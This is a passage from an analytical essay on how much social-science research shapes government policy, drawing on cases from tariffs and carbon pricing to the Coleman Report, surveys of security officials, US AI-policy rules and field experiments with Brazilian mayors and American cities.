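Instead of taxing carbon, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which paid companies and households to adopt clean energy. In 2025 a new Congress cut many of those incentives. Climate Action Tracker reports that in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the basis for regulating them. In September it repealed emissions standards for power plants. The United States still had no national carbon tax and was losing the regulations that the tax would have replaced. None of the eight proposals in the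 Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 119th Congress* (2026) had clear momentum.

### Blinder's explanation

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and then as vice chair of the Federal Reserve. His "lamppost theory" is that politicians use economists as a drunk uses a lamppost, for support rather than illumination. In Weiss's terms, he thinks most use of economics is symbolic. This would explain why economists' frequent testimony to Congress changes so little.

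In *Will the twain ever meet*, Blinder (2024) attributes this to politicians' incentives rather than ignorance. He imagines a tax break that gives ten people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. An economist would reject it because the losses total $20 million and the gains only $10 million. A politician sees ten people who will notice the money, know whom to thank and perhaps donate to a campaign. The other 20 million won't notice the lost dollar, and wouldn't change their vote over it if they did. Blinder concludes that it "would not help much" if politicians understood economics better, because they would still face the same incentives.

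The sugar duty fits this example closely. In 1935 the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made a similar argument about the whole 1930 tariff. He argued that producers lobbied hard because each stood to gain a lot, while the costs were spread too thinly for anyone to organise against them. But Irwin objects that Schattschneider relied on committee hearings, where producers did most of the talking, and overlooked the strong opposition on the floor of Congress. Manufacturers had not been demanding higher tariffs in 1928. Republican politicians offered protection to farmers, and other producers then took advantage. Blinder's arithmetic therefore better explains how the bill grew than why Congress started work on it.

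With a carbon tax, a few people lose a lot and many people gain a little. Blinder saw the effect in 1993, when Clinton proposed an energy tax. Members of Congress objected on behalf of farmers, coal miners and aluminium plants, and added so many exemptions that the administration settled for a small increase in the petrol tax. The sulphur dioxide scheme had softened such opposition by giving power companies their allowances free. The 2019 plan would have returned all the revenue to the public, leaving nothing to compensate the industries that stood to lose.

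Economists and politicians also look different distances ahead. Blinder says that political advisers often behave as if there were an election every Tuesday. Economists make the opposite mistake and compare the economy before a policy with the economy after everyone has adjusted, which may take decades. A trade agreement may eventually create better jobs than it destroys, but a worker who loses a job in San Antonio is unlikely to get one of the new jobs in San Francisco, and can vote against the politicians who supported the agreement at the next election.

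Voters may also want something different from what economists recommend. Economists usually ask whether a policy is efficient, while voters want to know who will lose and whether that is fair. Blinder notes that people tell pollsters they like the lower prices from free trade, but many oppose it when the question mentions job losses, even if their own jobs are safe. A politician who rejects economists' advice on trade may be representing those voters accurately.

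### Why monetary policy is an exception

Blinder claims that economists lack influence, but he makes one large exception for the Federal Reserve. Economists dominate its staff, as they do at other central banks. Congress has delegated decisions about interest rates to the Fed, so its economists do not need to persuade Congress or the president that higher rates are worth the pain.

Politicians accept this partly because it protects them. Higher interest rates make mortgages and business loans more expensive, and the central bank takes the blame. Congress did the same when it had to close military bases after the Cold War. Every base was in some member's district, so Congress had an independent commission choose which ones to close. Blinder thinks politicians are much more willing to give up decisions about who suffers than decisions about who benefits.

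In 2026 the Federal Reserve showed how much difference delegation can make. Trump wanted dramatic cuts in interest rates, but by late June the Fed had not cut its main rate at all that year. He had also tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that on 29 June the Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, but voted five to four to let Cook stay while she fought her dismissal. If Trump had controlled interest rates, they would probably have been lower. This is strong evidence that the Fed's independence affected the decision, but weaker evidence that economics did, since independent lawyers or bankers might also have refused to cut rates while inflation was high.

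Delegated power also depends on politics. The Supreme Court did not define how independent the Fed is when it ruled in the case of Fed governor Lisa Cook (Rugaber (2026), *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*). In October, Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and told her to attend a White House hearing (PBS News (2026), *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). The Democrats then won the Senate, and the journalist Neil Irwin expected them to block Fed nominees they considered too close to the president (Irwin (2026), *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*).

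### The Social Security reform of 1983

Congress does sometimes pass painful measures itself. When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the fund that pays Social Security, the US state pension, was running out of money, and without a change pensioners would soon have faced sharp cuts. Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission chaired by the economist Alan Greenspan, which in January 1983 recommended higher payroll taxes and a tax on some benefits. Congress went further and raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67. The House passed the reform 243 to 102 and the Senate 58 to 14.

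Blinder attributes this to the timing of the pain. The payroll tax rose in small steps over seven years. The retirement age began to rise only in 2000, and the increase took another 22 years. Politicians could immediately say that they had saved Social Security, while most of the people who would have to work longer were decades from retirement. The policy could still work despite the delay, because the pension fund needed money in the long run as well as the short run.

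It is not clear how much credit economists deserve. The fund was going to run short whatever they said, so Congress had to do something. Greenspan's commission gave both parties a plan they could support, but Congress added the higher retirement age. The reform is better evidence of how to make sound advice politically acceptable than of how much the advice mattered. A carbon tax that began very low and rose later would follow the same approach, although delay does more harm in that case because emissions build up in the meantime.

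### Economists' standing in the 2020s

Blinder thought this weakness had lasted for at least half a century. Others think economists once had more influence and recently lost it. Michigan Public's *Have economists gone out of fashion in Washington* describes economists' rise from the 1950s, when lawyers and businesspeople ran the Federal Reserve, to the late 1970s, when the government employed more than 6,000 economists. By 2024 the Fed's chair was a lawyer by training, the head of President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers had no economics degree, and both presidential candidates were proposing policies that most economists disliked. Yet Janet Yellen, an economist, was running the Treasury. Job titles and degrees are also a poor measure of influence. The first chair of the Council of Economic Advisers complained that Harry Truman, who had created it, took little interest in what economists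 thought.

Karen Dynan, a Harvard economist and former chief economist at the Treasury, wrote that economists were "increasingly sidelined". In *Reclaiming a Policy Role for Economists* (Dynan, 2025), she blamed political polarisation and unreliable sources of information, but also economists' own mistakes. Many were slow to see the danger in the housing bubble before the 2008 financial crisis, and many expected post-pandemic inflation to pass sooner than it did.

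Relations became more hostile in 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that American companies and consumers were paying for nearly all of Trump's new tariffs. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the paper an embarrassment and said that its authors should be punished (Rugaber, 2026, *WH adviser Hassett urges 'discipline' for Fed economists over tariff study*). A White House spokesman told Axios that economists had repeatedly predicted disasters that did not happen (*Parting the economic data fog over tariffs*, 2026). The administration plainly knew about the research. Its own economist attacked the paper, much as the lamppost theory would predict.

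Economists may regain some standing if ignoring them turns out badly. The political scientist Mark Hallerberg has found that governments often appoint economists to top posts during a crisis. Reason's *The Big Lesson of the 2020s* (2025), an opinion piece, argued that tariffs had already pushed manufacturing into recession and raised prices. But the White House says the economy grew faster and inflation cooled.

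### Would better communication help?

Dynan wants economists to admit their mistakes, use plain language and speak to the public as well as to officials, because politicians respond to voters. She also wants them to defend official statistics and to consider more carefully how people experience economic change. For example, workers who lose their jobs to imports often can't move to where the new jobs are, because housing there is too expensive or their families live elsewhere.

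These suggestions are sensible, but most of them do not solve the problem in Blinder's example. If an economist explained the imaginary tax break perfectly to all 20 million losers, each would still have lost only a dollar, which is little reason to fight it. In 1930 the economists wrote clearly, got on the front page and had most newspapers on their side, but they still lost. The economists who backed carbon dividends also lost, even though they told most families that they would come out ahead.

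Communication can have more effect when people are losing enough to care but don't know why, as airline passengers were before Senator Kennedy's hearings. Trust also matters, because voters who remember the bad inflation forecasts have a reason to ignore economists' warnings about tariffs, however clear they are.

Dynan's advice to offer alternatives that politicians can accept when the best policy has no chance comes closer to dealing with the problem. Blinder agrees and suggests improving the details of bills that are going to pass anyway. He thinks the Inflation Reduction Act was a much less efficient way to cut emissions than a carbon tax, but it became law and a carbon tax would have failed. The act's subsidies gave companies and households something to gain.

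Congress can also change the incentives through its own rules. Pay-as-you-go, the budget rule that helped persuade it to auction spectrum, applied to tax breaks as well as new spending. Under that rule, the sponsors of the tax break in Blinder's example would have had to say who would pay the $10 million, which would have given those people a reason to object. Blinder thinks pay-as-you-go played an important part in turning the federal deficit into a surplus by the end of the 1990s. Congress abolished the rule in 2002 to make way for large tax cuts.

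## Have sociology and political science had less effect than economics?

Sociologists and political scientists have probably changed fewer government decisions than economists have. Of the three routes to influence that Hirschman and Berman describe, the two disciplines have most lacked positions inside institutions. But even when officials had access to research from these disciplines, they used it less than economics research, for reasons that differ between sociology and political science.

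### The council that Congress did not create

The law that created the Council of Economic Advisers in 1946 also requires the council to report every year. In 1967 Walter Mondale, a senator from Minnesota, proposed an equivalent Council of Social Advisers. As Mondale (1970) explained in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*, it would have had three members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They would have developed statistics on matters such as health, housing, education and social mobility, and the president would have had to report on these to Congress each year.

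Mondale thought the government made bad decisions because it lacked such information. One example was the Job Corps, which trained poor young people for work. Government auditors found that each trainee cost $6,000 to $8,000 a year and that only 65 per cent could be called successful. The Nixon administration then cut the programme, and about 17,000 trainees lost their places. Mondale complained that those who made the cuts had hardly considered what prison or welfare would cost instead, or whether other programmes did better. When members of Congress asked for a comparison, the auditors said they had no data. One programme the administration had preferred turned out to succeed only 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

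The 1967 bill died in committee. The Senate passed a later version in September 1970, but the House did not act on it. Presidents Johnson and Nixon promised better social statistics, but their administrations opposed a new council because they thought existing offices could do the work. Nixon's urban affairs adviser, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, had been one of the bill's leading supporters, though, according to Time's *Social Policy*. Nixon set up a small research staff in the White House to study national goals, and disbanded it after one report.

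It is hard to say how much the council would have mattered. Mondale pointed out that administrations had at first opposed the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Security Council and the Council on Environmental Quality, but later came to respect all three. But he reassured critics that the new council's conclusions would not contradict the president's thinking. If so, the president might have gained less from its advice than his opponents gained from its statistics.

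### The Coleman Report

Sociologists sometimes got the government's attention without a council. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required a survey of unequal opportunity in American schools, and the Office of Education put James Coleman, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, in charge of it. The resulting report, *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (Coleman, 1966), is usually called the Coleman Report.

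In the autumn of 1965, Coleman's team collected data from 4,000 state schools. All pupils in the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth grades, and first-grade pupils in half the schools, took achievement tests and answered questions about their homes and ambitions. More than 645,000 pupils took part. Teachers and heads described their schools and their own training. About 30 per cent of the selected schools did not participate, but the researchers checked and concluded that including them would not have changed the results much.

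The survey confirmed that most children went to segregated schools. It also found that black pupils fell further behind as they grew older. In northeastern cities, they were 1.6 school years behind white pupils in the sixth grade and 3.3 in the twelfth.

The researchers found that, within each region, black and white schools had more similar resources than expected. Differences in buildings, books and curriculums explained little of the difference in test scores once they had allowed for pupils' family backgrounds, although most people had expected the researchers to blame poor facilities. Scores varied about four times as much between pupils at the same school as between schools. Schools mattered more to some children than to others. In the South, the school a child attended accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in achievement among black pupils and 10 per cent among white pupils.

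Good teachers helped, but a child's classmates seemed to matter more than anything else about the school. Children from homes with little education were likely to do better if their classmates came from more educated families. The survey measured family background crudely, for instance by asking whether there was an encyclopaedia at home. Because it observed pupils only once, and ambitious parents may have sought out better schools, it could not prove that classmates caused the higher scores. According to Education Next's *James Coleman and 20th Century School Reform*, the economists James Heckman and Derek Neal later called the effect of classmates the report's "least robust" finding.

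Officials were alarmed. President Johnson's education policy depended on the idea that better schools would help poor children catch up, and the government released the report over the Independence Day weekend, when few reporters were working. (Education Next says this kept the press quiet for a while, but Gamoran and Long (2006), in *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, a retrospective with the same title as the report, call it a vain attempt.)

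### What officials did with it

The Coleman Report made no recommendations, so people could draw their own conclusions. *What Difference Did the Coleman Report Make?* (Kantor and Lowe, 2017) describes how opposing sides cited it. Supporters of integration pointed to the finding about classmates. Floyd McKissick, who led the Congress of Racial Equality and wanted black communities to run their own schools, cited the finding that black pupils did better when they felt in control of their lives. He left out that they felt this more often in schools with more white pupils.

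The report's clearest implications were for spending. In 1965 Congress had begun giving extra money to schools with many poor children, and the report implied that this would achieve little. Congress kept the programme anyway. Chipman (1977), in *Nixon and Coleman*, says that Nixon at first intended to use the findings to justify cutting school aid, but signed a bill that increased it, because the money was popular in congressional districts.

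The report fitted better with what the government was already doing about segregation. The Johnson and Nixon administrations used the finding about classmates to reinforce their efforts to desegregate Southern schools, according to Education Next (2016). But the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and the Civil Rights Act already allowed officials to withhold money from districts that resisted. Officials would probably have pressed those districts without Coleman's evidence, so this use of the report looks mostly symbolic.

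Coleman also advised the Nixon administration directly, on a plan to help school districts that were desegregating. Nixon (1970) requested $1.5 billion for the plan in his *Special Message to the Congress Proposing the Emergency School Aid Act*. Meanwhile, the administration was leaving more of the enforcement of desegregation to the courts. Coleman fought this, and claimed that integration could close as much as 30 per cent of the gap between black and white pupils. Chipman thinks this claim went beyond Coleman's own research. Coleman lost, and after six months the administration turned to Alexander Bickel, a Yale professor who doubted that full integration was possible.

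Some critics later blamed Coleman for the change in policy, but Chipman shows that it had begun before Coleman arrived. Leon Panetta, who had run civil rights enforcement, testified that Senator John Stennis of Mississippi had threatened to stop leading the Senate fight for Nixon's missile defence system if the government kept pressing for integration. Coleman had a specific channel to the president and an alternative policy still under consideration, but he could offer nothing to match Stennis's support.

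The report may have had more effect on how people thought. Before it, equal opportunity in education usually meant equal resources. Afterwards, as Kantor and Lowe explain, officials and researchers increasingly judged schools by whether children from different backgrounds achieved similar results. Education Next's *Seeds of Reform Sown by Moynihan (and Coleman)* traces today's emphasis on test scores and accountability to the report and to Moynihan, who drew on it when he wrote Nixon's education proposals of March 1970, many of which Congress at first ignored. This change in thinking is a good example of conceptual use, although nobody can say when, or whether, schools would have begun to focus on results without Coleman's report.

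### Whether judges needed the evidence

Courts made many of the decisions about segregation, and some judges used the Coleman Report. In 1967 Judge J. Skelly Wright drew on its data when he ordered the school board in Washington, D.C. to reduce inequalities between schools. But a citation in a ruling, like one in a policy document, doesn't show whether the research changed the decision. Ryan (2003), in *The Limited Influence of Social Science Evidence in Modern Desegregation Cases*, argues that such evidence rarely determined the outcome.

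In the most famous example, *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court cited research in a footnote to support its view that segregation harmed black children. Soon afterwards, it outlawed segregated buses, beaches and golf courses, citing only *Brown*. Nobody had shown that segregation in these places harmed children's education, so Ryan thinks the justices had decided that segregation was wrong and used the research to make a controversial ruling look less like a moral judgement.

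Later rulings made research even less relevant. Between 1968 and 1973 the Court told lower courts to presume that segregation in a district with a history of discrimination resulted from that discrimination. School boards found this almost impossible to disprove and had to desegregate as far as practicable. Coleman had tried to find out whether black pupils would learn more as a result, but the answer made no legal difference.

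Lawyers kept calling social scientists as witnesses anyway. *The Relevance of Irrelevant Testimony* explains that the lawyers hoped to win judges over to a general view of race and education, even when the testimony had little to do with the legal issues. This may have worked on some judges, though Ryan accepts that there is no direct way to find out.

### The dispute over white flight

In 1975 Coleman, Sara Kelly and James Moore published a study of school enrolment between 1968 and 1973. By then many courts were ordering districts to send children by bus to schools outside their neighbourhoods. The study found that white families were leaving large cities faster where schools were desegregating. Coleman concluded that court-ordered busing could defeat its own purpose by leaving fewer white children in the city for black children to go to school with. "Busing has not worked," he said, according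 to Time's *Coleman*.

Many supporters of desegregation felt betrayed. Ravitch describes bitter attacks by the civil rights leader Roy Wilkins and the psychologist Kenneth Clark, whose work the Court had cited in *Brown*. Some sociologists tried and failed to have Coleman expelled from the American Sociological Association, according to New World Encyclopedia's *James S. Coleman*.

Other objections were scientific. Thomas Pettigrew, a social psychologist at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that white families had been moving to the suburbs since the Second World War and might have left because of urban decay or lower taxes. He also objected to basing policy on unpublished data. Coleman had first cited the country's 20 largest school districts, but then said his conclusions applied to only eight cities.

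Christine Rossell, a political scientist, studied 86 northern districts and at first found little or no white flight. After adding Southern districts and newer data, she changed her mind and wrote in The Public Interest that several recent studies supported Coleman's main argument. Plans that bused white children to black schools sped up the loss of white pupils in the year they began. Coleman was therefore largely right about the effect, although he had announced it before he had good enough evidence.

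It is much less clear that he changed any decisions. He gave evidence against busing in Boston, where he said it had increased the number of white children leaving the public schools by 12 per cent, but the appeals court upheld the busing plan. In Dallas in 1976, sociologists testified for both sides, as *The Demographic Impact of School Desegregation Policy* recounts. Opponents of busing gained a distinguished ally in Coleman, but the Supreme Court had made its biggest retreat a year before his study, when it severely restricted busing between cities and their suburbs.

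### What security officials want from political scientists

Political scientists study war, alliances and diplomacy, so they might expect national security officials to use their research the most. In 2011, two political scientists at the University of Notre Dame, Paul Avey and Michael Desch, asked officials how useful they found academic research. The survey was for people who had held senior posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, mainly in the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council. Avey and Desch found contact details for 915 of them, and 234 completed the survey.

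The table gives some of the ratings from Avey and Desch (2013), *2011 Policymaker Survey*, as percentages of those who answered each question. Formal models are mathematical descriptions of how governments or leaders would behave if they pursued their goals rationally.

| | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not very or not at all useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disciplines** | | | |
| Economics | 64 | 35 | 2 |
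| Political science | 33 | 49 | 18 |
| Sociology | 15 | 61 | 24 |
| **Methods** | | | |
| Contemporary case studies | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| Quantitative analysis | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Formal models | 4 | 36 | 59 |

Officials liked history and the study of particular regions even more than economics. Economists did well even though only 6 per cent of the officials had trained mainly in economics, compared with 15 per cent in political science and 30 per cent in international affairs.

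Most officials used academic ideas, and 45 per cent said they related arguments from social science to their work at least a few times a week. But when asked how, 69 per cent said the arguments provided intellectual background, and only 13 per cent said the arguments applied directly. These answers are close to what Weiss found.

Desch blames political scientists for their lack of influence. He argues, most fully in his 2019 book *Cult of the Irrelevant*, that the discipline came to value sophisticated methods over questions that matter to policymakers, because universities reward technique. Officials' views give his argument some support. Avey and Desch (2014), in *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research*, report that officials objected to jargon and to the emphasis on quantitative studies. In the survey, one official dismissed virtually every article in the discipline's leading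 journal. Failure to understand the methods can't fully explain these objections. The gap between scholars and officials tended to be wider for more educated officials, according to a passage from the researchers' paper quoted in LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014).

However, the survey does not fully fit Desch's argument. Officials had a low opinion of formal models, but 71 per cent thought quantitative analysis at least somewhat useful. Economics also did much better than political science, though it uses more mathematics. One official listed complex statistics as useless "except economics". Officials may accept difficult methods from economists because economists can turn the results into a price, a forecast or an estimate of cost.

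Officials may also use formal theory without recognising it. Several praised the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who used game theory to study nuclear deterrence. Nearly all the officials knew the theory that two countries are less likely to fight if each could destroy the other after being attacked, and 56 per cent of those who knew it said it influenced their work. Somebody had to work out that theory before officials could read about it in a newspaper, and political scientists who build models could reasonably say they are doing the same kind of work.

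Others have criticised the survey's choice of respondents. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that most were senior and from the Defense Department, while junior staff across the government often make more use of research. A junior analyst who reads a statistical study may summarise it in a memo for a boss who never sees the statistics. The Monkey Cage's *Why do policy makers hate international relations scholarship* (2013) predicted that attitudes might improve as academics gained more incentives and places to write for officials. Researchers have since surveyed officials who work on trade and development as well as security. But according to TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022*, only 291 of the 3,579 people contacted in the latest round replied, so the answers may come mostly from people who already like research.

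### A sociologist in the White House

Alondra Nelson is the clearest case of a sociologist affecting AI policy, and she held the kind of post that Mondale had wanted to create. She joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021 and ran it for most of 2022, while it was preparing the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint set out five protections that people should have: safe and effective systems, freedom from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, an explanation when an automated system affects them, and a human to turn to when something goes wrong.

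The Blueprint was only advice, but parts of it became binding. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told the White House budget office to set minimum rules for federal agencies whose AI systems affected people's rights or safety. The order said that some of the required practices came from the Blueprint and from a framework for managing AI risks by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. These practices included consulting the public, checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency was using AI, and letting them appeal to a human. The budget office issued the rules in March 2024, and agencies generally had to stop using any system that did not meet them by December.

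This case does fairly well on the four tests for influence. The rules were a real decision, and NIST's voluntary framework was a realistic alternative. The Stone Center notes that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the approach behind that framework. The route is also clear, since the order names the Blueprint, although Nelson had left the government by then. The fourth test is harder, because Biden would probably have done something about discrimination anyway. He had made racial equity a priority from his first day in office, and civil rights groups wanted protection from biased algorithms. But the detailed list of practices owes a good deal to the Blueprint. All of this bound private companies only indirectly, when they sold systems to the government.

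Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April his budget office replaced the rules for agencies. The new rules still required agencies to test important systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They dropped the specific requirements to look for and reduce discrimination, which were closest to what sociologists had wanted. Nelson may have had little influence even on the parts that survived, because Trump had already told agencies in a 2020 order to monitor their AI systems and keep them safe and accurate.

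In 2024, before these changes, Law and McCall argued for more policy-oriented sociology. According to the Stone Center, they wanted sociologists to study how technology companies shape the debate over AI policy, how AI interacts with social structure, what different groups mean by fair AI, how public information differs from company-owned data, and how the public could have more say in governing AI.

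Some of this could be useful to officials who want to regulate AI. Research on what different groups consider fair, for example, could help an agency decide whom to consult before it uses a system to award benefits. But the protections against discrimination disappeared in 2025 because Congress had never put them into law and a new president could revoke, alone, the executive order they depended on, not because research was lacking.

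## Do officials change course when they are shown research?

We can't know how the FCC would have sold licences if auction theorists had not been involved in 1993. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can give evidence to randomly chosen officials, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do. Economists have done this with Brazilian mayors, and have also tracked whether American cities acted on the results of trials they had run themselves. Many officials took research seriously, but their governments often didn't act on good results, even when doing so was cheap and uncontroversial.

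### What Brazilian officials made of research

Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have a lot of control over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments at meetings of a national association of local governments, covering 2,150 municipalities.

One experiment tested whether officials wanted research and believed it. The 764 participants, nearly half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers offered them the result of a trial of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole. Each official had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result. They offered 45 on average, worth about $36, and 99 per cent offered something. In most cases the researchers then showed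 the result without taking any tickets, so that officials with little interest saw it too.

A weight, w, describes how far an official's estimate moved:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study's result

The value of w runs from 0, for an official who ignores the study, to 1, for one who adopts its result. The average was about one third. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read that a study had found 0.1 would typically settle on 0.3. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. An extra year of high school in Brazil is associated with a gain of about 0.2.) But 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimates, and 15 per cent moved them away from the study's result. Rounding may explain some of these answers, since officials could only answer in steps of 0.1.

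Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much more as statistical theory recommends. The American national study had 38 times as many participants as the Michigan one. Under simple assumptions, officials should have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their prior opinion, but they gave it only about five times as much. On average, they did not favour results that confirmed what they already thought. This is some evidence against Blinder's view that politicians want economics only to support positions they already hold, although a politician risks nothing by changing an answer privately on a tablet.

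### The tax letters

The other experiment measured what mayors did. In late 2016 the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay local taxes. A presenter described trials of these letters. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10 per cent, and one that also mentioned that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

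Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. Among those whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were using reminders. Attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. This estimate applies only to mayors who attended. Most invited mayors did not, so inviting a mayor raised the chance of adoption by only about 4 points.

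This is cleaner evidence of influence than any of the historical cases. The mayors without invitations show what the others would have done, and lobbying and local politics should have been much the same in both groups. It is less certain that the research itself persuaded anyone. Mayors may have only learned that reminder letters existed, or they may have followed the advice because it came from Harvard and Columbia. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they found that mayors who attended, and their tax officials, later estimated the letters' effect more accurately. If the session had only made mayors think harder about tax, it might also have led municipalities to offer taxpayers financial incentives, but it did not.

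### What American cities did with their own results

The Brazilian mayors heard about trials run elsewhere. American cities that run their own trials should find it easier to act on the results, because the evidence is local and their staff helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter or email, such as a request to pay an overdue traffic fine. The new versions raised the average response rate from about 15 to 17 per cent.

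The researchers asked every department what it had sent since. The cities had adopted a new version in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 per cent.

| Kind of trial | Share of trials in which the city adopted a new version |
|---|---|
| New version did clearly better | 30% |
| New version did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| New version did worse | 25% |
| City already sent the message before the trial | 67% |
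| City first sent the message in the trial | 12% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version of a message that had done worse in a trial as one that had clearly done better. They adopted 38 per cent of the versions with the largest effects and 17 per cent of those with the smallest, but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance. Whether the city had already been sending a similar message mattered far more.

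DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia. A city that already writes to people about unpaid fines has staff and a procedure for doing so, and only needs to change the wording. If the city first sent such letters during the trial, someone has to decide to continue and find staff to do the work. The cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place.

Other explanations fit less well. Postage can't be the main obstacle, because the pattern was the same for emails, which cost almost nothing. Differences in how well cities are run don't fully explain the gap, because it also appeared between trials in the same city. However, the researchers did not randomly decide which messages would be new, so departments may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, a department might have had more faith in a letter it already relied on.

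The cities had also understood the evidence. Some staff still remembered the results years later, and 14 of the 15 recollections were correct. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, the employees put more emphasis on leaders making it a priority than on money or training. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful.

Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar teams, to predict the results. Their guess of 32 per cent for the overall rate was close, but they expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, and it was 55. They also expected cities to respond much more to the size of the effect than they did. Academics who assume that policy changes mainly because a result is convincing may be making the same mistake.

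DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that, because so few cities adopted what they had tested, they gained only a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting every version that worked. But the count of adoptions leaves out some indirect influence. One department stopped texting people about court hearings after its trial, but now sends similarly worded texts about citations. In Weiss's terms, this looks more like conceptual than instrumental use.

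### Good news and uncertainty

Officials who want to follow the evidence can still misread it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 per cent were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies.

Participants imagined a programme to get more children into school and estimated how likely each of its possible effects was. An official might, for example, think a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points likely, and no gain at all unlikely but possible. Participants then saw hypothetical results, which the researchers randomly made better or worse than each person had expected. The researchers also varied the confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain a result is.

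The policymakers began with higher expectations than the academics and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the existing studies. Participants in general changed their expectations more in response to good news than to bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the confidence intervals, though the evidence for this is weaker. In a simulation by Vivalt and Coville, someone with these habits who read six studies would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, whereas a perfectly logical reader would expect 4.1. That person would also be too confident, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent too narrow.

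The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers. But Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials. Their work involved a different kind of official and real studies instead of invented ones, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Uncertainty affected how people allocated money in an experiment by Vivalt and Coville. They asked 308 participants to divide a real sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and told them that one participant's choice would be carried out. Participants who saw wider confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and more to research. People also responded better to uncertainty when they saw the number of participants in a study instead of a confidence interval. Researchers who brief officials could easily present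 uncertainty this way.

### Citations and party politics

None of these experiments involved a dispute between political parties. Most of the evidence on such disputes comes from citations. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, April 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific papers as those under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite them as right-leaning ones.

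The two sides also cited different work. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers were cited by both, about half the share the researchers would expect if party made no difference. They give the example of two think-tank documents on the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on how the gains are distributed, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited papers almost entirely on jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers between them, with one in common.

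This fits Blinder's lamppost theory, but citations can't prove it, for the same reason they could not show influence on obesity policy in New South Wales. Hjort and colleagues could compare mayors they had invited with mayors they had not, but citation counts have no such comparison group. The gap between the parties also has several possible causes, including trust in scientists. In a survey of about 3,500 people working in and around government, 96 per cent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. Another possible cause is that scientists lean Democratic and may do more research on subjects Democrats care about.

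Citations of computer science are more divided by party than citations of economics. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) reports that both sides cited the same economics papers about half as often as they would if party made no difference, and the same computer science papers only 20 to 25 per cent as often. This is a bad sign for agreement on technical evidence about AI, although much of the computer science cited may not be about AI.

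### How much of this applies to AI?

A few experiments have involved AI directly. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. Some offices received expert information, some a story, and some only a description of the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended an online seminar. Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that stories drew as much engagement as expert information. The experiment shows what gets legislators' attention, but it did not measure whether they voted differently.

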